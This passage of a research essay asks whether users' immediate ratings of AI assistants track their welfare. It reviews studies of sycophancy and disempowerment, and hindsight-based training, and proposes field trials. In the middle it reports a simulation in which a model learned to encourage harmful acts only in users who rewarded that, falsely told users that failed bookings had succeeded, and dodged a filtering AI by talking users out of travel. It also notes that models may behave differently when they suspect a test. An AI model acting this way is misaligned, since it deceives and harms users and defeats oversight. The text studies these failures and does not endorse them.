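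Over the same period, participants in every group continued to prefer advice from close friends and family to advice from the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. Both differences are about 0.2 SD.

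One possible explanation for the result on social satisfaction is that a friend who needs a story explained twice seems worse when compared with an AI that always understands at once. However, the researchers had listed this outcome in advance as exploratory, and they found no effect on three of their four main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and thinking oneself better than average. The difference in satisfaction was also between users of two AIs, so it does not show how satisfied people would have been without any AI.

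In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person in a quarrel more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side. Blame is different from willingness to apologize, so this does not contradict the earlier results. But it makes it more likely that the critical AI produced some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

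Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly with each of the three AIs, unlabeled and in random order, and then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, and they were more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

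A pairwise choice or a thumbs-up records which reply someone preferred but not why. If people choose an AI because it is easy to talk to, a preference model trained on their choices will still score its replies as better answers.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Experimenters can't ethically encourage a participant's delusions to see how the participant rates the result, but researchers can look for such cases in real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used the company's assistant, Claude, to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential," the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or hand the AI decisions that depend on the user's values.

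Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. In a typical severe case involving false beliefs, a user described a plot against them and Claude confirmed it. In one involving personal decisions, a user might ask Claude to write every message in a courtship and send each one unchanged.

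To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified about 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

This evidence is observational, so it can't show that the worrying content caused the high ratings. Users who ask Claude to make their romantic decisions may be unusually fond of it and might have rated a more balanced conversation just as highly. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Still, the result agrees with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which randomly assigned who received flattery.

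Ratings were below average when a conversation contained signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. This is unsurprising, because those signs often included expressions of regret. The ratings compare different conversations, so they don't show that users changed their minds about the same replies. When users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, their ratings stayed above average. A user who still holds the false belief has no reason to give a low rating to the assistant that confirmed it, however long the company waits before asking.

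Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would give higher scores to disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies and had Claude produce 32 replies to each. From larger and larger sets of these replies, they picked the one that scored highest with a preference model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The share of disempowering replies among those picked barely changed as the sets grew. More careful training data had apparently removed the bias toward disempowering replies that seems to exist in users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but selecting replies with the preference model did not make disempowering ones less common either. The test was rough because the AI that labeled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

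### Learning which users will reward bad advice

An early simulation suggests that when only a few users reward harmful replies, the other users' ratings may not outweigh theirs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another AI. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely, then used the updated model in the next round.

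In one setting, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but the researchers made some "gameable," meaning that they rewarded the therapist for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the therapist learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice.

Even when most users reward only sound advice, training can favor an assistant that gives the rest encouragement instead. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and two give one only to encouragement. An assistant gets 98 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sound advice, two if it encourages everyone, and all 100 if it can tell the users apart and respond accordingly. Training therefore favors telling them apart, and an A/B test comparing average ratings would record this as an improvement.

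In another setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the user could not see that the booking had failed. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of traveling, which the second AI was less likely to catch.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training mix did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the mix. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

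Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond, including which ones would reward harmful behavior. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such behavior if some users reward it, but it does not measure how common those users are or how current training methods would handle their feedback. The researchers argue that a small minority of real users probably do reward harmful behavior, and in the simulation a small minority was enough for the model to learn it.

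### Rating a reply after its consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. Waiting is slow, however, and some consequences are too serious to let happen for the sake of a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the consequences instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows in an online shop:

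1. A simulated customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the full details of three models, but the customer has to ask.
2. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the three or none.
3. A separate AI, called the world model, simulates what happens next. The customer might find out that the new television does not have 8K resolution.
4. An AI judge standing in for the customer compares two such conversations, knowing how both turned out, and picks the better one.
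5. Training makes the assistant more likely to reply as it did in the preferred conversation.

Ordinary training on ratings skips the third step, so the judge has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant's words affect that guess, so the assistant can earn a high rating by making false promises. In the new method, its words can still affect what the customer buys, but not what the product turns out to be like. The world model may be wrong about the television, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to exploit them.

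True utility is the researchers' score for how well each customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 for a television when a $400 one would have been suitable scores 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. When training used partial hindsight instead, both rose.

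Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, half using each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
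| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants, with the worse one slightly ahead.

Among people who used the assistant trained on hindsight, those who gave higher ratings at the end of the conversation tended to have done better. There was no significant link for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. The comparison is imprecise, with about 100 people per group, but it fits a familiar problem with proxies, which is that a rating can be a fair guide to quality until a developer trains a model to raise it.

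Shopping suits this method unusually well because the customer finds out at once whether the product has, for example, 8K resolution. To evaluate advice about whether to leave a marriage, the world model would have to simulate years of two people's lives, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Even in the shopping experiment, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating would not be lower if the assistant had wrongly talked them out of a good television.

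Simulated hindsight also has the biases of real hindsight. If an assistant persuades Bob to believe in conspiracy theories, an accurate simulation of Bob a year later will rate the assistant highly. The method stops rewarding assistants for misleading people about facts they will later discover, but it still rewards them for changing what people want.

### What immediate ratings get right

Much of what people ask an assistant to do is easy to check. About 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled involved software development, where a user can often run the code before rating it. Fewer than 1% of the software conversations had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful in many cases, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company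 could therefore give more weight to ratings from users who have already seen the result than to ratings from users who have only read the advice.

Some people also value validation for its own sake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users who were coping with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem said that an affirming chatbot had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Others said they had wasted work on bad ideas or developed a dependence they compared to addiction.

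The researchers estimated that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behavior and 9.46% was negative. These figures can't show which view is more common among users in general, because people who post about ChatGPT are not typical users and the method, counting emotional words from a standard list, can't recognize sarcasm. Still, the accounts are a reason not to treat every high rating of a comforting reply as a mistake. If welfare means feeling good, the comfort is a benefit, at least while it lasts.

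Many users want a less agreeable assistant. About 8% of the Reddit discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable, and when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice, 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging AI. A company that trains one assistant on everyone's ratings will tend to give these people the style that the majority prefers. Letting each user pick a style would avoid that, but Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that it would protect the people who pick flattery. Their participants chose after three exchanges with each AI, without knowing that three weeks with the sycophantic one had left other people slightly less satisfied with their friends.

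## How could field experiments test whether more capable assistants serve their users?

In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people chose between AIs after exchanging only a few messages with each one. A better test would let people use an assistant for months and see the results of its help before judging it. Researchers would also need a standard of success, which they could draw from the aims published by companies that build assistants.

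### What developers say assistants are for

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 29, 2026 version starts from five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

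OpenAI's Model Spec also addresses the problem of ratings. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what a person really wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For example, the model can tell a user that they might later regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

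OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives an aim that is easier to measure: people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People can return out of habit, so a trial should test whether returning means ChatGPT is useful to them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that people's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection, and that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models in September 2026. Its guiding idea, "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026), is too general to test.

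| Stated aim | What a trial could measure |
|---|---|
| People get done what they came for (OpenAI) | The person writes down a goal at the start and reports a week later whether they met it |
| People can understand, choose and act for themselves (OpenAI) | How well the person does a similar task without the assistant |
| The model doesn't say what it thinks people want to hear (OpenAI) | Whether the answer changes when researchers remove the user's opinion from the question |
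| People rely on the assistant only in ways they would endorse (Anthropic) | The kinds of help the person approved of in advance, compared with the kinds they used |
| People feel better off (Anthropic) | Mood, and a rating given days later |

Being able to do a task alone matters only to people who want that ability. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Researchers should therefore ask participants before the trial which skills they want to keep or gain. Feeling better off is the weakest outcome in the table, because flattery also produces that feeling.

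Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict and that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. A field experiment in which thousands of people used an assistant for their own purposes would supply many such cases.

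### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a developer takes one model and trains two versions of it. The "instant" version learns from ratings that users give right after a reply. The "delayed" version learns from ratings that users give once they know how things turned out. The two versions have the same name, speed, price and appearance. The trial then runs as follows:

1. Everyone uses the developer's ordinary assistant for two weeks. Participants fill in questionnaires, rate some conversations, and write down what they want help with and what they want to keep doing themselves.
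2. A computer assigns half of them to each version for twelve weeks. They know that there are two versions and that the developer trained them differently, but not how, or which one they have.
3. The software picks one conversation in ten at random. The participant rates half of these on the spot. A week later, the participant sees all of them again and says whether each one helped, given what they know now.
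4. Researchers collect results that don't depend on the participant's opinion, such as whether code is still in use a month later, whether a job application led to an interview, or how a student did in an exam taken without the assistant.
5. Everyone switches to the other version for four weeks, then chooses which one to keep for the next year at no charge.

Random selection in the third step matters because people who volunteer ratings may differ from those who don't. Asking for only the later rating on half of the conversations shows whether an early rating influences it. At the end, researchers should ask participants to guess which version they had first. If about half are right, the blinding worked.

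The comparison of ratings and results uses only the first twelve weeks, because habits formed with one version may carry over to the other. The last step measures what people prefer after using an assistant, which is different from the preference they express when they read about a product. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment in which about 5,000 American adults choose ten times among hypothetical assistants that differ in price, performance and provider. That design can show how much people expect to value a feature, but not whether they would still want the assistant after using it for a while.

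Researchers could learn more by asking participants to choose between the two versions twice, on the first day after the switch and again four weeks later. They could also show a random half of participants how their own tasks had turned out with each version. If that half chose the delayed version more often than the other participants did, the others were choosing with too little information.

### What would count as a gap

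Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish which results would lead to which conclusion. They might decide that differences in delayed judgments smaller than 0.05 SD don't matter, and commit to this reading:

| Ratings on the spot | Delayed judgments | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Instant version higher | Delayed version higher | Immediate ratings reward something users later regret |
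| Instant version higher | Difference smaller than 0.05 SD | The extra approval brings no lasting benefit |
| Instant version higher | Instant version higher | Immediate ratings are a good guide |
| No clear difference | Delayed version higher | Immediate ratings miss something users care about |

Researchers should also say what they will do if the measures of welfare disagree. A student might judge the instant version more helpful a week later and still do worse in the exam. Averaging the two measures would hide that disagreement, so researchers should report both. If most people choose to keep the instant version even after seeing that their tasks went worse with it, they may value its company more than the results, and the trial's results would not justify overruling their choice.

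A gap can also be real but too small to matter. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran two field experiments with the French public employment service, comparing ways of recommending vacancies to job seekers. Their model gives each vacancy a chance of success *p* and a surplus Δ, which is how far the job exceeds the least attractive one worth applying for at those odds. With the spread of personal tastes set to 1:

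chance of applying = 1/(1 + e^−Δ)

value of seeing the vacancy = *p* × ln(1 + e^Δ)

An application shows that a job is worth applying for, but not how much the person stands to gain. For example, suppose a museum job has a surplus of 0.5 and a 10% chance of success, and a bakery job has a surplus of zero and a 50% chance. People apply to the museum 62% of the time and to the bakery 50% of the time, so a system that ranks by predicted applications puts the museum first, even though seeing the museum job is worth only 0.10 and seeing the bakery job is worth 0.35.

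In the second experiment, a system based on applications did much better than the researchers' two original systems, one based on stated preferences and the other on predicted hiring. A system designed to approximate the best ranking for welfare did only slightly better than the application-based one, so behavior was a fairly good guide to welfare in this setting.

The gap may be larger for assistants, because Bied and colleagues' model assumes that job seekers know their chance of success when they apply, whereas people who ask an assistant for advice often can't tell how good the advice is. Bied and colleagues also use their model to infer welfare from applications and hiring, without asking people later whether they were glad they got the job.

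### How many people it would take

With *n* people using each version, chance alone produces a difference between the averages of about √(2/*n*) SD. At the 5% threshold, a difference counts as significant if it is 1.96 times that size. To exceed this 80% of the time, the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 times, or 2.8 times in all. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

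people per version = 15.7/*d*²

Researchers need fewer participants if they also survey them before the trial. If people's answers before the trial have a correlation of *r* with their answers afterwards, researchers can subtract the part of the later answers that the earlier ones predict, which multiplies the required sample size by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 cuts it almost in half.

Stray and colleagues budgeted about $50,000 to recruit and pay about 1,500 people for each ranking algorithm in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, or about $33 a person. The last column uses this rate. Each person was to use the extension for four months and answer three surveys.

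| Effect (SD) | People per version | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.7 | Cost for both versions, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 | $53,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 4,700 | 3,200 | $213,000 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 13,100 | 8,900 | $593,000 |

An effect of 0.05 SD is a sensible target for detection, since giving up Facebook altogether improved emotional state by 0.06 SD. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers need to start with 4,000 people per version instead of 3,200, at a cost of about $267,000. Ruling out a difference as large as 0.05 SD takes about a third more people than detecting one, because the whole confidence interval has to fit between −0.05 and +0.05.

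These costs leave out training and running the assistants, paying staff, and checking results such as exam marks. More frequent surveys would also raise the payments. But the largest sample in the table is small for a company. Two groups of 17,400 would be fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

Recruiting more participants doesn't correct the bias that arises when the two versions lose different kinds of people. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* told competitors that their changes must not make people want to leave the experiment. An assistant that contradicts its users may drive away the ones who dislike criticism, so researchers should keep paying people to answer surveys after they stop using it.

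### When the assistant works alone

Suppose a woman asks an agent to plan and book a family trip. The agent works overnight, and she spends four minutes reading the result. We can't judge from the time she spent whether the bookings were good. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that its agent can complete some tasks without the user being in the app.

Companies could still tune such an agent to maximize the number of tasks people hand over or the months they stay subscribed. An agent that left parts of a task unfinished might score well on the first measure, because each part would become a new task. Researchers can guard against this by measuring how much time the agent saves on each task. Before handing over the trip, the woman estimates that it would take her three hours. She then spends 10 minutes explaining what she wants, 20 checking the plan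 and 45 fixing a hotel booked for the wrong week, so the agent has saved her 105 minutes. Her estimate may be off, but people assigned to the two versions should make similar errors, so the comparison is still fair.

Users will easily notice on arrival if an assistant booked the wrong hotel, but they may approve a tax return or a long piece of software that contains serious mistakes. Researchers could ask experts to check a random sample of this work without telling them which version of the assistant produced it. If one version makes a serious error in 10% of tax returns and the other in 6%, researchers would need to check about 720 returns per version to detect the difference. Expert time is expensive, and some future work may be too difficult for experts to assess. Researchers would then have to rely on formal checks, such as computer-verified proofs, or wait to see the consequences.

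Users who can't judge the work may also ask the assistant whether it went well. Because the assistant can influence how users evaluate it, researchers should run the surveys outside the product. They can also check whether the assistant has changed what people want by comparing users' later judgments with the wishes they wrote down at the start and with the views of people who never used that version.

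### What an average leaves out

An assistant that writes persuasive complaints may help the person who sends them but waste the time of the people who have to answer. A trial that assigns individuals to different versions of the assistant misses this harm, which also affects the control group if its members work in the same office. Researchers could instead assign whole workplaces or schools to a version and survey everyone there, including people who don't use the assistant.

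Randomizing whole workplaces requires a larger sample because colleagues resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. With 50 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.02 between colleagues' answers, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about 2. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD without baseline data would then take about 250 workplaces per version. The experiment would still miss effects that spread beyond the workplace, for example through the job market.

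Rare crises are even harder to detect. Suppose a version drives one user in 2,000 into a crisis that lowers their well-being by 3 SD. Average well-being would fall by 0.0015 SD, and detecting that would take about 7 million people per version. Counting crises directly would take only about 47,000 people per version if they happened to one in 1,000 users of one version and one in 2,000 users of the other. A large company could run an experiment of that size, but few outside researchers could afford to.

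Developers therefore need separate tests for such cases. Anthropic evaluates how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for grading long conversations. These tests can expose a dangerous reply before anyone receives it, though they cover only the situations their designers thought of. While the trial runs, an independent board should review every serious incident and have the power to stop the trial. If 3,000 people use a version without a crisis, the board can conclude that the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, but not that it is zero.

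### When the model changes before the trial ends

The trial takes 18 weeks, including two weeks of baseline use, before anyone makes a final choice. By then the developer may have replaced the model, which would limit the value of even a precise result.

The researchers can avoid this by assigning people to a training target instead of a particular model. Each time the developer releases a new model, it trains one copy on immediate ratings and another on delayed ones, and participants move to the new copy with the same target. The trial then measures the effect of the target across several generations of models. It could also show whether the gap between the two copies widens as assistants become more capable, which a trial of one model can't show. However, the developer has to tune every model twice, and an unusual release could affect one copy more than the other.

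Researchers could also run shorter experiments in sequence. Bied and colleagues treated their two experiments as beta tests, using the results of the first to design the recommenders in the second. This would work for effects that appear within weeks, such as disappointment with bad advice, but not for the slow loss of a skill.

### Who could run such a trial

Developers could start running these experiments now, because they have the users, can train the versions, and already run A/B tests with ratings. But a company that finds a gap has an interest in not reporting it, as the dispute over Meta's unpublished Project Mercury illustrates. Publishing the plan in advance helps, because readers will know if a result is missing. An agreement that outside researchers will analyze the data and publish whatever they find is stronger protection, and Meta accepted such terms for its 2020 election study.

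Public institutions have different incentives. Bied and colleagues worked with the French employment service under an agreement that gave them full intellectual freedom, and they registered both experiments. Lee and Yang ask how people would respond to an AI assistant provided by the public sector. A government that offered one could build trials into the service from the start.

Without a developer's help, researchers can train their own versions of a publicly downloadable model, as Kirk and colleagues did, and offer them free to volunteers. But volunteers may keep using a better commercial assistant for anything important. Researchers could instead buy access to a commercial model and build their own app around it. For each question, the app would request sixteen replies and show the one that scored highest with the researchers' own reward model, trained on either immediate or delayed ratings.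 This imitates tuning without changing the model. It costs sixteen times as much per reply, and it can't select a good answer if none of the sixteen is good.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests how developers could let outsiders experiment on their products without handing over their models. Anyone could propose a ranking algorithm, expert judges assessed the entries, and an academic team ran the experiment and offered the winners co-authorship. To protect participants' privacy, the final algorithms could not send data to outside services. A developer could hold a similar contest for training targets. An independent team could assign users to groups and receive the scores, while the conversations stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance the new Spec strikes, and a contest would also let critics test their alternatives.

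### What participants should know

Companies routinely test versions of a product without telling users, but a trial that follows people's jobs, exams and relationships needs their informed consent. Getting that consent makes it harder to keep participants blind, because those who learn that one version may flatter them will look for flattery. Researchers can instead tell participants that the versions were trained differently, that one may give worse advice, and that a full explanation will follow at the end. Participants must also be free to leave at any time and keep what they have earned.

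Researchers should not give participants a version of the assistant that they expect to be harmful. Comparing two versions that a company might reasonably release is easier to defend, especially when one resembles what people already use. An ethics committee would probably want to exclude people in a mental health crisis. This would protect them, but the results would not show that the assistant is safe for some of the users it is most likely to harm.

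Participants may ask the assistant about people who have not agreed to take part in the experiment. If a participant asks for advice about a quarrel with her brother, researchers can ask her whether they made up, but they should not contact him or publish details of the quarrel unless he consents.

Trials with real users also avoid a weakness of laboratory tests, where models often suspect they are being tested and may behave differently. Under the new Spec, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, but running more simulations can't confirm that they do. In a field experiment, a request to book a trip comes from someone who intends to travel. To avoid revealing the study to the assistant, researchers should send their surveys separately and leave any mention of the study out of the assistant's instructions.
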